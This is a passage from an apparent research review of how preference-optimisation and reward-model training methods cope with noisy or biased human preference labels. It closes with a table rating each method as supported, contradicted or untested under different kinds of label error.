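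With random flips and a fixed number of judgments, labelling new pairs once each should help more than collecting three votes per pair. The debiased loss needs no extra judgments and would also correct the margins, while an ensemble of five reward models would need roughly five times the training compute. A useful experiment would run all of these options, count the judgments and compute each one uses, and repeat the test with label errors that depend on response length. Cho and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind for compute, without added flips. One pass of GAPO scored 35.7% on AlpacaEval 2, while two passes of SimPO, which took about the same time, scored 33.0%.

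In the table below, "supported" means that a method beat ordinary training (or single labels, for voting), "contradicted" means that it did not, and "both" means that results conflict. Most of the support comes from tests by a method's own inventors. The entry for voting on human labels is based on Chen and colleagues' classification tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues did not add biased flips, so the entry for ensembles under bias is based on the lists and long summaries that their ensembles failed to prevent.

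| Method | Random flips | Errors on close pairs | Errors that follow a bias | Human labels, no added flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting at equal cost | Untested | Untested | Untested | Contradicted |
| Estimating annotators' reliability | Supported | Untested | Untested | Supported |
| Label smoothing | Both | Untested | Both | Contradicted |
| Debiased loss (robust DPO) | Supported | Untested | Both | Supported |
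| SymPO and Dr. DPO | Both | Supported | Both | Supported |
| Dropping, reversing or capping suspect labels | Supported | Supported | Supported | Both |
| GAPO | Supported | Untested | Supported | Supported |
| PORT | Supported | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| CNRPO | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested |
| DPO-PRO, flip rate below one half | Both | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Plain classification | Untested | Both | Untested | Untested |
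| Ensemble with an uncertainty penalty | Supported | Untested | Contradicted | Supported |
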